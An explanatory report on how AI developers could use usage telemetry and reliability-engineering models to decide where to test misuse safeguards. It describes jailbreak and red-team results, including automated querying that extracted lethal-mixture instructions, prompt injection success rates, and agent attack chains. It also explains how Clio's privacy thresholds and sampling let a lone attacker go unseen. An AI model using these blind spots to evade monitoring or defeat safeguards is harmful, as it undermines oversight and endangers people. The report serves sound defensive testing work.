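# Using production usage data to set priorities for testing AI misuse safeguards

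## What usage data and safeguard testing are, and why testers must choose

Companies that offer AI systems to the public try to prevent harmful uses, such as writing malware or planning a biological attack, and they test whether these safeguards work. Testing takes skilled people and a great deal of computing, and no company has enough of either to test every way customers use its product. Companies also keep detailed records of what customers do, so they could focus testing on the most common uses, but whether they should depends on the purpose of the tests.

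### Safeguards and attempts to defeat them

A misuse safeguard is a measure meant to stop people from using an AI system for harm. In *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, divides safeguards into three types. System safeguards keep people who have access to the system from getting harmful behavior out of it. Access safeguards keep people who would misuse the system from reaching it. Maintenance safeguards keep the other safeguards effective as new attacks appear.

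Developers usually use several safeguards together. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, and they run classifiers, which are separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous uses. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes another safeguard, account enforcement, in which the company warns or bans customers after a pattern of violations. Before launching a tool that lets its model Claude operate a computer, Anthropic found in testing that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam. It then added the option to disable the tool for accounts that showed signs of misuse. OpenAI describes a similar set of safeguards that includes trained refusals, classifiers, and offline detection and disruption of threats.

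Adversarial testing, also called red teaming, means trying to defeat a safeguard to find its weaknesses. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that when one system refused to help AISI's red team, the team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions until it produced step-by-step instructions for making a lethal mixture at home. The same team took about six hours to get hacking tips from what was then OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

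Developers run such tests on a larger scale. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, techniques that work across many harmful requests. Anthropic ran a public bug bounty for Claude Fable 5, which rewarded outsiders for reporting weaknesses in the model's safeguards. SC Media reports that the bounty drew about 100,000 attempts and an estimated 1,000 hours of effort. Participants found no universal jailbreaks, but they found two jailbreaks that worked on specific, simpler tasks.

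Results like these apply only to what the testers attacked, which may be one layer of safeguards or all of them together. For example, the jailbreak scores in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) come from testing the model without the classifiers used in the finished product.

### Agents, configurations and records of use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions, such as running code or sending messages to other agents. Red teams test whether a prompt can make a chatbot produce harmful text. When they test an agent, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), they look for harmful actions caused by a sequence of inputs, possibly across several tools, sessions and other agents. One method the paper describes is to plant something early in a chain of steps, trigger it later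 and trace how the effect spreads.

The same agent product can be a different test target depending on its configuration, which is the combination of model, tools, permissions and interface that a person uses. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asks the user by default to approve each action, but users can let it proceed without asking. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions chose full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions chose it in more than 40%. An approval prompt can protect a careful user from an agent's mistakes, but it does little to stop a user who intends harm, so the permissions that matter most for misuse testing are those that determine what the agent can access.

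Usage telemetry is the record of how people use a deployed product. Analysts usually study it in aggregate rather than as individual conversations. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024), for instance, groups conversations into topics and shows analysts only the groups. In its study of agents, Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls, each a single use of a tool by an agent, from customers who build on its models. Claude classified nearly half of them as software engineering and only 0.8% as irreversible. A later Anthropic analysis covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026.

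Testers can see from numbers like these where the activity is. A tester who set priorities by activity would give far more attention to a safeguard for programming agents than to one for agents that trade securities or handle medical records.

### Why nobody can test everything

Suppose an agent product offers three models, eight sets of tools, three permission settings and two interfaces, which makes 3 × 8 × 3 × 2 = 144 configurations. Testing each in ten languages and at three task lengths gives 4,320 cases. If every case took the six hours that AISI's team spent on ChatGPT, testing them all would take 25,920 hours, or about thirteen years for one team working 2,000 hours a year. Adding one set of tools would create another 540 cases, and real products are often larger than this example.

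Testers need not treat all these cases as separate problems. A jailbreak that works with one set of tools may well work with the next, and a good sample can represent many similar cases. But it is hard to know which results carry over. According to the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, published by the research organization FAR.AI, testers needed about five hours to get past one model's safeguards on a narrow class of biological requests and about ten minutes on other harmful categories. The speaker attributed the gap to companies' investment in protecting a few areas. Results also don't reliably carry over from one model to the next. AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart, although it has found weaknesses in every system it has tested.

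Agents make substitution even harder. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) locates weaknesses in four layers: the servers, the tools and the protocols that connect them, the agent's behavior, and the model itself. A scan for known software flaws can cover much of the server layer with little effort. Weaknesses in an agent's behavior appear only while it runs and someone interacts with it, so reading the code generally does not reveal them.

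The time it takes to run an agent varies enormously. In Anthropic's data, the median stretch of work by Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, while one in a thousand ran longer than 45 minutes. Some multi-agent systems operate for hours. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists similarly long runs in research benchmarks: 24 hours for one attempt at a machine-learning contest in MLE-Bench, 12 hours for reproducing one research paper in PaperBench, and up to 8 hours for a task in RE-Bench. These benchmarks measure ability rather than safeguards, but testing whether an agent will complete a long harmful project also requires letting the project run.

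Testers who stop a run too early may wrongly conclude that an agent is harmless. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a fixed limit on computing cut off the longest tasks first. One of AISI's simulated cyberattacks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, and no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens, the small units of text that models process. Even if every run could finish, testing would still be incomplete, because each further step multiplies the number of possible action sequences. For this reason, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) calls exhaustive testing of long tasks intractable and recommends testing selected "dangerous chains" and cases taken from past incidents.

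Testers also need to repeat runs, because a model can behave differently on the same task and one run proves little. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, paired 9 models with 9 benchmarks, and running all 81 combinations once cost about $40,000. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* estimates that eight repetitions would cost about $320,000.

A large developer can afford that sum and use it to test more, but time is harder to buy. METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, runs each of its tasks six times, which comes to about 1,000 runs per model. The runs take a day in theory, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that broken infrastructure and human review stretch the process to at least one or two weeks, and that METR skips some models for lack of capacity. AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports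 that tests are becoming longer and more expensive while rapid releases leave less time to run them. Human attackers also have limited time. Among the exercises that *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) reviewed, the time they were given ranged from 30 minutes to two weeks.

### How often a safeguard fails, and whether an attacker can make it fail

To choose between tests, testers need to know what they are trying to learn. People debating this often confuse the question of how often a safeguard will fail in ordinary use with the question of whether someone determined to defeat it can do so.

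The question about ordinary use is what share of requests result in failures. Some of these requests are harmful, including those from people who ask on impulse and give up at the first refusal. Testers can estimate the failure rate from a representative sample of requests, and a larger sample gives a better estimate. Usage telemetry is the natural source for such a sample. OpenAI already uses unreleased models to replay past conversations for this purpose. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), however, the method cannot be expected to measure behavior rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

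A determined attacker chooses requests deliberately, sees what the system refuses, and tries something else. If each of *n* independent attempts has probability *p* of success, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A safeguard that fails on average once in 1,000 attempts therefore has a 0.1% chance of failing on a single attempt, but about a 63% chance of failing at least once in 1,000. Real attackers may do better than the formula suggests, because they learn from each refusal and can reuse and share a phrasing that works. They may do worse if the developer monitors accounts and bans them long before the thousandth attempt.

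OpenAI scores some of its tests to account for repeated attempts. In one jailbreak test in the GPT-6 Astra system card, the attackers adapt over several turns, and the model passes only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n* attempts allowed. The card also reports a test of prompt injection, an attack in which a third party hides instructions in material that an agent reads. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed was 8.5% for GPT-6 Astra, against 27.0% for its predecessor. Prompt injection is not quite misuse in the sense above, because the victim may be the user, but repeated attempts matter in the same way.

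Confusing the two questions leads to two kinds of error. Readers can mistake high failure rates under attack for the rates to expect in ordinary use. OpenAI cautions that error rates on its deliberately difficult test sets do not represent average production traffic. The opposite error, taking a clean record in ordinary use as evidence of strength against attackers, is more dangerous. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tried automated attacks on two Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests, and reports a wide gap between looking safe in casual use and being safe under attack. Its results apply only to those model versions, and to each category of harm separately, but *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) also supports the general point. It likens testing AI defenses to computer security, where experts often build an attack by hand for one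 particular defense. Such an attack cannot appear in usage data until someone uses it.

For the same reason, a draft scale from Anthropic for grading cybersecurity jailbreaks doesn't consider how often a jailbreak has been used. It scores how much a jailbreak lets attackers do beyond what their existing tools allow, how many kinds of task it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into a working attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. A jailbreak that nobody has used yet can therefore receive the highest grade.

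Ordinary failures still matter. A mild failure that recurs across millions of conversations can do more total damage than a severe one that a single expert causes once, and a team that tests only against highly skilled attackers could miss it. The dispute is therefore about how to divide a limited testing budget between ordinary failures and expert attacks, and which evidence should guide that decision.

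### The main positions

Usage weighting gives each configuration or kind of request a share of testing equal to its share of observed traffic, on the grounds that failures in the most heavily used ones will reach the most people. Weighting by known attackers focuses testing where threat intelligence (evidence from investigations, banned accounts and outside partners) shows that actual attackers have been active. Weighting by the worst credible attack prioritizes the most damaging thing a capable opponent could plausibly do, even if few customers use the configuration that makes it possible. Combined approaches divide the budget. For instance, traffic can guide most of the tests while every configuration gets a minimum of adversarial testing. OpenAI leans toward a combined approach, calling its replay method "a complement to, not a replacement for" red teaming.

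## How usage shares become a testing budget

Usage weighting gives each type of use the same share of tests as its share of recorded traffic, so a use that makes up 15% of traffic gets 15% of the tests. Telephone software engineers used this rule long before AI agents existed, and researchers have argued for decades about when it works better than testing aimed at suspected faults. The rule doesn't account for how much damage each failure does, which varies enormously among the kinds of misuse that safeguards are meant to stop.

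### The operational profile

The rule depends on an operational profile, which gives the probability of each kind of input or operation in real use. John Musa, an engineer at AT&T Bell Laboratories, and two co-authors introduced the idea in 1987. As Musa recounted in *The Operational Profile* (1996), they wanted the reliability measured in testing to reflect how customers used the product.

An operation is a major task that returns control to the system when it is complete. StickyMinds' *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper* uses the example of Fone Follower, a telephone product whose operations include entering a phone number and processing a fax call. In lecture slides, Musa (1999) gave a probability of 0.18 to one kind of voice call that someone answers, 0.17 to the same kind of call when nobody answers, and 0.15 to a fax call. Another slide, *Allocate test cases to operations based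 on operational profile* (1999), accordingly gives fax calls 15% of the test cases, which would be 150 in a plan with 1,000 cases.

Companies often stop testing when the release date arrives, whether or not the testers have finished. Musa (1993), in *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering*, pointed out that if tests follow the profile, the most-used operations will have had the most testing whenever testing stops, and the product will be as reliable as anyone could practically make it in the time. Musa similarly argued that when testers retest a changed product this way, the new faults they are most likely to find are the ones that affect reliability most.

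A product with many settings needs a profile with more than one level. Juhlin (1992), in *Implementing operational profiles to measure system reliability*, split the profile into a configuration profile and a usage profile, which reduced the wide variation among customers to a set of test environments that a commercial team could run. An agent developer could do the same. If 6% of sessions run in a configuration that gives the agent a command line, and 10% of those sessions involve scanning a network, then network scanning in that configuration makes up 0.6% of traffic and would get 0.6% of the tests.

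Practitioners sometimes considered more than frequency. In *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, a tutorial based on Musa's courses, Williams (2014) distributes tests using both operational profiles and how critical each operation is.

Profiles used to be expensive to build. Engineers often had to estimate them from market research or similar products before their own product had any customers. An AI developer with a product already on the market can count sessions instead, although the counts describe past use.

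### Following the profile or looking for faults

*Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability* (Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues, 1998) distinguishes operational testing, which simulates normal use, from debug testing, which looks for bugs where testers expect them. In the late 1990s only a small minority of industrial organizations used operational testing, and most used debug testing. Adversarial testing is closest to debug testing, because red teams choose prompts for their chance of causing a failure, even if ordinary customers would rarely write them.

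In the Cleanroom method of software development, programmers generally did no debug testing, on the theory that careful design and random system-level tests would do better. Experienced developers of flight-control software found the idea of giving up debug testing deeply disturbing.

Earlier studies had compared the two by how likely each was to find a failure. Frankl and colleagues compared them by delivered reliability, their term for how reliable the product is after testers have repaired everything they found.

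Their simplest model has a single failure region, meaning a set of inputs that one repair would fix. Let *q* be the chance that a random input from ordinary use lands in the region, and *d* the chance that a debug test does. The region survives *T* tests only if every one of them misses it. The chance of failure that users can expect afterwards is therefore:

- with operational testing, *q*(1 − *q*)ᵀ
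- with debug testing, *q*(1 − *d*)ᵀ

When both kinds of test cost the same, debug testing is better whenever *d* is greater than *q*. If debug tests cost more, testers should roughly compare *d* times the number of debug tests they can afford with *q* times the number of operational tests they can afford. Suppose ordinary users trigger a failure once in 100,000 requests (*q*) and a red team triggers it once in 500 attempts (*d*). The red team's attempts are worth the money unless each costs more than 200 times as much as an ordinary test.

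When a program has several failure regions, finding more failures can mean improving the product less. Frankl and colleagues describe a "debugger's nightmare" in which testers keep finding and fixing problems that almost no user would meet, while a common one remains. Good intuition about where the faults are may not prevent this. In one of their examples, a large failure region affects 1% of use and five small ones affect 0.1% each. The testers have six tests and want to get the total failure rate down to 1%. If they divide the tests among six parts of the program and are certain to hit each small region, they always succeed. If their chance of hitting each small region is 50%, which is still 500 times the rate at which users would run into it, they succeed only 4.1% of the time. Random tests drawn from the usage profile succeed 5.8% of the time.

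The better method can also change as testing goes on. In another example, debug testing was very good at finding the largest of 20 failure regions and nearly useless at finding the others. Debug testing gave the more reliable product after 400 tests, but operational testing caught up after about 1,318 tests. After 10,000 tests, the remaining failure rate was 0.07% with operational testing and 0.19% with debug testing.

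More recently, researchers have applied this model to self-driving cars, which companies can test by driving many ordinary miles or by staging dangerous scenarios. Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, conclude that neither approach is always better. One of their cases, adapted from Frankl and colleagues, compares dividing tests equally among *n* kinds of situation with dividing them in proportion to use. Suppose the only failure region lies within one kind of situation, and a test there is equally likely to hit it under either plan. As a rule of thumb, equal division is then better if that situation accounts for much less than 1/*n* of use, and worse if it accounts for much more. For a product with 144 configurations, the dividing line would be a traffic share of about 0.7%.

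The 1998 paper's point that operational testing almost never finds failures users would almost never trigger is especially relevant to misuse. Debug testing offers the only hope of removing such failures, but it cannot show how reliable the product has become. The paper's model also measures a bug's importance only by how often users would encounter it, so a spam message and instructions for a biological weapon would count the same if users encountered them equally often. Frankl and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in a footnote and suggest applying their results separately to failures of different severity.

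### The case for following the traffic

Usage weighting has considerable advantages when requests come from ordinary customers. Testers can allocate tests in proportion to traffic without knowing where a safeguard is weak, and they can use the same tests to find failures to repair and, because the sample is representative, to estimate the failure rate.

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) make the argument for modern AI models in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a model misclassifies it, such as a slightly distorted picture. Researchers had become good at generating such examples, but many were unrealistic or would rarely occur in practice. Zhao and colleagues argue that a team with a limited budget is likely to waste it on these. They propose looking instead for "operational" adversarial examples,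 which come from the parts of the input space that people use most.

Old studies of IBM software found that many bugs would each have taken about 5,000 years of normal operation to appear. The 2021 paper puts the share of such bugs at about a third, while Zhao and colleagues' 2025 paper on self-driving cars puts it at over 60%. At either share, a team could fix many bugs without customers noticing a difference.

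In 2021, Zhao and colleagues proposed learning the usage profile, choosing inputs that are both common and likely to be near a failure, and searching around them for changes that fool the model. They would then retrain the model, measure its reliability, and repeat the process. They consider it inefficient to allocate tests strictly in proportion to use, because most ordinary inputs cause no failure. The proposal was a research plan, with no experiment yet to show how much it would reduce testing.

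The argument assumes that testers can learn the distribution of inputs and that this distribution does not change in response to the tests. This is reasonable for most customers. Someone who plans to give an agent a spreadsheet tomorrow will do so whether or not the developer tested spreadsheets today. But Zhao and colleagues' 2021 work uses "adversarial" to describe inputs altered by natural conditions, and it leaves out malicious attacks because attackers' behavior is hard to predict with a distribution. Their argument therefore supports using traffic to test for ordinary failures, including failures on harmful requests made on impulse, but it gives no reason to expect attackers to concentrate on the most common uses.

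### Adding the size of the loss

Even for ordinary use, frequency is only part of what a tester needs. Ordinary harm can be defined as the sum, over all configurations, of usage share × failure chance × loss:

*H* = Σ *sᵢ* × *fᵢ*(*hᵢ*) × *Lᵢ*

Here *sᵢ* is the share of traffic in configuration *i*, *hᵢ* is the number of hours testers spend on it, *fᵢ*(*hᵢ*) is the chance that its safeguard fails after that much testing and repair, and *Lᵢ* is the loss from one failure. The total, *H*, is the average loss per use.

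In misuse testing, a configuration's share of all traffic stands in for its share of the requests that the safeguard should stop, which is harder to count. The two shares are the same only if such requests are equally common in every configuration. If one request in 1,000 is harmful in one configuration and one in 50 is harmful in another, using total traffic understates the second configuration's weight relative to the first by a factor of 20.

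A tester with *T* hours wants to make *H* as small as possible. Suppose the next hour spent on one configuration would reduce harm more than the last hour spent on another. Moving an hour from the second to the first would then improve the plan. The tester can keep doing this until the last hour in every tested configuration is worth the same amount, λ:

−*sᵢ* × *Lᵢ* × *fᵢ*′(*hᵢ*) = λ

The term *fᵢ*′ is the rate at which the failure chance changes with another hour of testing, and it has a minus sign because the chance is falling. A configuration whose first hour would be worth less than λ gets no testing. The solution is optimal as long as each extra hour on a configuration reduces its failure chance by less than the hour before.

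To get actual hours, the tester has to assume how quickly testing pays off. A common assumption is exponential decline, in which each hour removes the same fraction of the remaining failure chance. Cao, Dong and colleagues (2013), in *Robust Dynamic Selection of Tested Modules in Software Testing Process*, cite earlier evidence that the time needed to detect a software defect is close to exponentially distributed. If *fᵢ*(*hᵢ*) = *a* × exp(−*hᵢ*/*k*) for all *n* configurations, the condition above becomes:

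*hᵢ* = *T*/*n* + *k* × [ln(*sᵢLᵢ*) − the average of ln(*sⱼLⱼ*) over all configurations]

The tester first divides the hours equally among the configurations, then raises or lowers each allocation according to the logarithm of that configuration's share × loss. Any configuration with a negative result gets zero hours, and the tester repeats the calculation for the rest.

Different assumptions lead to different rules for allocating tests. *Collective Risk Minimization via a Bayesian Model for Statistical Software Testing* (Haensel, Adriano and colleagues, 2020) derives test plans for self-driving cars by multiplying how often a situation occurs, the estimated chance of failure and the severity of an accident. It estimates the chance of failure after *t* successful tests as 1/(2 + *t*). Under that formula, the best number of tests grows roughly with the square root of frequency × severity, so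 a situation that is 100 times as common but equally severe gets about ten times as many tests. In this model, tests that find nothing to repair still lower the estimated risk because they provide evidence of safety.

Strictly proportional testing is also optimal, but only if every failure is equally harmful and the chance of failure falls by the same amount each time testing hours double. If the chance falls in any other way, even a developer who cares only about the number of failures should depart from the traffic shares.

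### A worked example

The following figures are invented. An agent product has four configurations, A to D, and its developer has 1,000 hours for testing. The chance of failure in each configuration is 0.5 × exp(−hours/100), so 100 hours of testing reduce it by about 63%. A starting chance of 0.5 is far higher than a real product should have, but changing it would only scale the harm figures and leave the best division of hours the same.

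| Configuration | Share of traffic | Loss per failure | Hours by traffic | Resulting harm | Hours by risk | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 1 | 700 | 0.0003 | 238 | 0.032 |
| B | 24% | 20 | 240 | 0.218 | 430 | 0.033 |
| C | 5.9% | 10 | 59 | 0.164 | 220 | 0.033 |
| D | 0.1% | 200 | 1 | 0.099 | 112 | 0.033 |
| Total | 100% | | 1,000 | about 0.48 | 1,000 | about 0.13 |

Dividing the hours by traffic gives configuration A 700 hours, most of which achieve almost nothing. Moving one hour from A to B would then prevent about 680 times as much harm as it added. Risk weighting, which here means using the formula above to minimize ordinary harm, cuts the total by nearly three quarters and leaves all four configurations contributing about the same amount of harm. Under exponential decline, the value of another hour is proportional to the harm that remains, so when the configurations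 contribute equal harm, moving hours between them can't reduce the total.

The largest reduction in harm is in B, which is both common and fairly harmful, and the next largest is in C. Harm from D, the rare and dangerous configuration, falls by only 0.066, even though its testing time rises from one hour to 112. D matters far more to an attacker, who can choose it even if few customers do.

In this example, simpler plans also result in less ordinary harm than dividing the hours by traffic share. Giving each configuration 250 hours results in harm of about 0.26. Dividing the hours in proportion to share × loss results in about 0.30, more than the equal division, because it puts 763 hours into B. A developer with good estimates of both frequency and loss can therefore still waste much of the budget by allocating hours in proportion to them.

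The best allocation also depends on the size of the budget. If the developer assigns hours one at a time to wherever they help most, the first 190 or so all go to B. A comes next, followed by C, and D receives nothing until the total passes about 551 hours. With a 500-hour budget, the plan that minimizes ordinary harm would therefore leave D, the most dangerous configuration, untested. Frankl and colleagues found a similar pattern in their model, where a team with a single test should concentrate on the most common failure and a team with more tests should spread its effort more evenly.

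These results do not depend on assuming exponential decline. With 1,000 tests and the failure formula that Haensel and colleagues used, the best plan would be about 197 tests for A, 519 for B, 180 for C and 104 for D. The number of tests for B differs by almost 90 between the two assumptions, but both give D more than 100 times as many tests as it would get based on its share of traffic.

Usage telemetry supplies only one of the three quantities in the formula, the usage share. Testers can estimate the failure curve from earlier rounds of testing if they recorded how much each round improved the safeguard. They have to judge the loss by considering what someone could do after a failure, and they may have little experience to base this on for the worst kinds of misuse. Because the formula multiplies share by loss, a tenfold mistake about D's loss affects D's weight as much as a tenfold mistake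 about its share. If the true loss were 2,000 instead of 200, D should get about 285 hours.

### When the profile is wrong

A testing plan that suits one usage profile may do badly under another. Cao and colleagues studied this with a model of a program divided into modules, each with a known number of defects. The tester picks a module for each test and removes any defects the test reveals. After release, customers may use the modules in different proportions than the tester expected.

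Knowing the profile was valuable in their model. In one example, customers spent 80% of their time in the second of two modules, and the tester had 40 tests. Choosing tests to suit customers' actual use gave an expected reliability of 0.538, compared with 0.472 when tests were chosen to remove as many defects as possible.

The loss from a mistaken profile was smaller. In another two-module example, customers used both modules equally, but the tester knew only that the first module's share was between 48% and 62%. A tester who assumed 52% lost about 0.1% of the reliability that a correct profile would have allowed, while one who assumed 62% lost about 3.4%. Cao and colleagues also calculated a robust plan, which makes the worst result in the possible range as good as it can be. It lost about 0.8%. The robust plan protected against a large mistake, but a tester whose guess was within six percentage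 points of the true share would have done slightly better without it.

These losses are small partly because there were only two modules and the range was narrow. Rare configurations can cause more trouble because their shares can multiply. One with 0.1% of traffic can become ten times as common if a single large customer adopts it. Suppose this happens to D in the invented example, so that its share rises from 0.1% to 1% and A's falls from 70% to 69.1%. Ordinary harm rises from 0.48 to about 1.37 under the old traffic-based plan. Under the old risk-weighted plan, it rises from 0.13 to about 0.42, compared with 0.23 under a plan made for the new shares.

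A team's reliability measurements can become outdated in the same way. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, notes that reliability test results apply to one particular profile. Bishop's method adjusts a worst-case estimate according to how much more or less often each part of the program runs under the new profile. In some cases it gives a maximum failure rate for any profile. However, the method relies on counting how often segments of code run, and a language model's refusals do not correspond to separate segments of code.

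Developers can also keep updating the usage profile and reallocate tests as it changes. Haensel and colleagues pooled driving data from many simulated cars and recalculated the risk as the data changed. While the cars stayed in one city, the system needed almost no new tests. When they began moving to a second city with different streets, the risk rose, and the system kept the estimated risk below a fixed limit by scheduling more tests for the situations that had become more common.

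An agent developer could do something similar whenever a new tool or a large customer changes the traffic. But the method responds only to changes that appear in the counts. In the simulation, a situation that no car had yet encountered had a count of zero, so a formula that multiplies by usage share assigns it no tests, no matter how severe an accident there would be.

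## What privacy-preserving usage analysis shows and hides

The simulated cars in Haensel and colleagues' study reported every situation they met. AI developers have a harder time counting what their customers do because much of the record is private conversations. When Anthropic examined a sample of raw Claude conversations, about 10% contained details that could identify a person or a small group. Tools such as Clio show analysts only groups of conversations. These tools give a good picture of what large numbers of people do, but they can easily miss a single attacker, and they don't receive some customers' conversations at all.

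### From conversations to counted groups

Anthropic described Clio in December 2024 and has since renamed it Anthropic Insights. Clio takes a random sample of conversations and processes it in five steps:

1. It extracts facets, which are attributes of a conversation such as its language, its number of turns or the task the user wants done. Ordinary code counts the turns. Claude answers open questions, such as what the user's overall request was, in at most two sentences.
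2. A second model turns each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings have similar numbers. The k-means algorithm then sorts the summaries into *k* clusters. It places *k* centers, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each center to the average of its summaries, and repeats.
3. Claude reads 50 random summaries from each cluster, along with 50 similar ones from outside it, and writes a title and a short description that set the cluster apart.
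4. Claude proposes broader categories, removes duplicates and assigns each cluster to a category. Repeating this produces a hierarchy, with a few dozen broad topics at the top and thousands of narrow ones at the bottom.
5. Analysts explore the clusters on a map or a tree, and can color them by another facet, such as the share of requests that Claude refused.

The size of each cluster, which a tester might read as its share of usage, depends on how Anthropic draws the sample. Sometimes Anthropic samples conversations, so each counts equally. At other times it samples Claude's replies and keeps one per conversation, which favors long conversations. In a small sample of replies, a conversation with 100 replies is nearly 100 times as likely to appear as a conversation with one. Agent sessions vary so much in length that the two methods could lead to very different test plans for the same product.

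Clio has four layers of privacy protection. Claude leaves private details out of each summary. Clio discards any cluster below an aggregation threshold, which sets a minimum number of accounts and conversations. Claude leaves out private details again when it describes the clusters, and a model then checks the descriptions and removes any cluster that still contains private information.

Anthropic tested these layers on 5,000 conversations. About 10% of the raw conversations contained private information, compared with about 1.5% of the summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. An automated auditor made these judgments, and it had been right on 98% of 1,237 difficult examples. Anthropic counts anything that would identify a 15-person business as private, so if the protections work as intended, they also hide a criminal group of that size.

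### How accurate the groups are

Anthropic tested whether Clio recovers the right mix of topics by generating 19,476 artificial chats in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio grouped the chats without help, then matched its groups to the list of topics. It put 94% of the chats under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing.

Clio was less accurate on the material that matters most to misuse testers. On 19,488 artificial chats about harmful subjects, such as making illegal drugs, it was right 84% of the time. Anthropic thinks the accuracy was lower partly because Claude tends to avoid these subjects, which hurt both the analysis and the quality of the artificial chats. Some of the harmful topics also overlapped.

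Both tests averaged about 1,000 conversations per topic, so they show how well Clio handles common topics, but not how well it would handle a topic with five conversations. Small error rates can also badly distort the share of a rare category. Suppose 1,000 conversations in a million are about making weapons, and Clio correctly files 840 of them. If it also misfiles 0.5% of the other 999,000 under weapons, the category will contain 5,835 conversations, nearly six times the true number.

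Staff also checked Claude's summaries against 200 real conversations. The summaries were accurate for 93% of randomly chosen conversations and 98% of those that safety systems had flagged. The main problem was that summaries of long conversations on several topics sometimes left out requests. Claude usually kept the more harmful requests, so the omissions matter less for safety work than for measuring ordinary use.

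Running Clio is cheap. Anthropic estimated that analyzing 100,000 conversations averaging 1,000 tokens each would cost $48.81, including $45 to read and summarize them. If agent sessions averaged 100,000 tokens, the total would be about $2,500 at the same prices, which any large developer could afford.

### Why a lone attacker drops out

Suppose Clio keeps a cluster only if it contains at least 20 accounts and 100 conversations. (Anthropic does not publish the real minimums.) If someone develops malware over 3,000 conversations from one account, Clio discards the resulting cluster because it has too few accounts. It would do the same if three partners worked from one account each. The account minimum is meant to keep analysts from learning what a single customer has been doing.

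An attacker's conversations may never form their own cluster. The k-means algorithm assigns every conversation to a cluster, so 50 hostile requests about breaking into networks might end up among 10,000 harmless requests about network security. That cluster would pass the threshold, but Claude names it after reading 50 random summaries, and there is only about a 22% chance that any of them describes a hostile request. Claude is also instructed to choose a name that reflects most of the summaries, so one alarming summary should not change it.

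Usage analysis can reveal an attack only if the sample includes it. Suppose customers hold a billion conversations and 50 of them belong to a serious attack. A random sample of one million includes one conversation in 1,000, so on average it would contain 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.05 of the hostile conversations. There is about a 95% chance that it contains none.

The developer would need to sample about 58 million conversations to have a 95% chance of including at least one hostile conversation. At Clio's estimated price, this would cost roughly $28,000, and analyzing all one billion conversations would cost about $490,000. A large developer could pay for either, but the hostile conversations would be only a handful of summaries among tens of millions, and the threshold and the cluster names could still hide them.

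Stronger privacy guarantees would make lone attackers even harder to see. Anthropic found formal guarantees difficult to apply to Clio because it produces free-text descriptions. Google's Urania system analyzes chatbot use with one such guarantee, differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the results barely depend on any one person. Adding or removing one person's data can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of *e*^ε, where the analyst chooses ε.

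Suppose a differentially private analysis has an ε of 1 and, without the attacker's data, would have a 0.1% chance of reporting a cluster about nerve agents. With the attacker's data, the chance can be at most *e* × 0.1%, or about 0.27%. If each account counts as a separate person, the limit for a group with five accounts is *e*⁵ × 0.1%, or about 15%. For seven accounts, the formula gives more than 100%, so it no longer sets a limit. The analysis can therefore report a large network of accounts, but it would break its privacy guarantee if it reliably revealed lone attackers.

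### What Clio finds without the thresholds

When Anthropic's safety staff use Clio to look for misuse, they turn off the aggregation thresholds and the final privacy check. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* confirms that they can link the results to individual accounts and that only a small number of authorized employees may see them. These runs also include some traffic from customers who build on Anthropic's models, which the 2024 paper's usage figures leave out. The thresholds that keep a lone attacker out of the published figures therefore don't prevent Anthropic's investigators from finding one.

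Anthropic considers Clio unsuitable for finding rare but very consequential behavior, such as a single case of extreme misuse. Clio looks for patterns across many conversations, so it can miss an isolated case even without a minimum cluster size. Catching such cases requires other safeguards, such as classifiers that check each conversation. Anthropic also warns that Clio cannot prove that a particular kind of misuse is absent.

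Clio is much better at finding coordinated groups. In September 2024 it revealed a network of automated accounts producing keywords for search-engine spam. None of the individual conversations broke Anthropic's rules, but different accounts kept making the same request, and Anthropic banned the accounts. In another case, many accounts used an identical, complicated prompt to get sexually explicit role-play from Claude. A third investigation found accounts reselling access to Claude. Because Clio groups conversations by meaning, it caught some activity that a search for matching text would have missed.

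In October 2024, Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer. Staff then ran Clio on a large sample of conversations in which Claude had done so, and used the results to improve the safeguards and act against accounts that had broken the rules. Anthropic had tested the feature before launch but didn't expect testers to have thought of everything. A new feature has no usage history, so early monitoring like this could provide the first evidence for deciding what to test next.

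Anthropic also used Clio to check its safety classifiers. Claude rated how concerning each of 500,000 sampled conversations was on a scale of 1 to 5. Anthropic then compared each cluster's average rating with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The correlation was 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Clusters where the two measures disagreed pointed to possible classifier mistakes.

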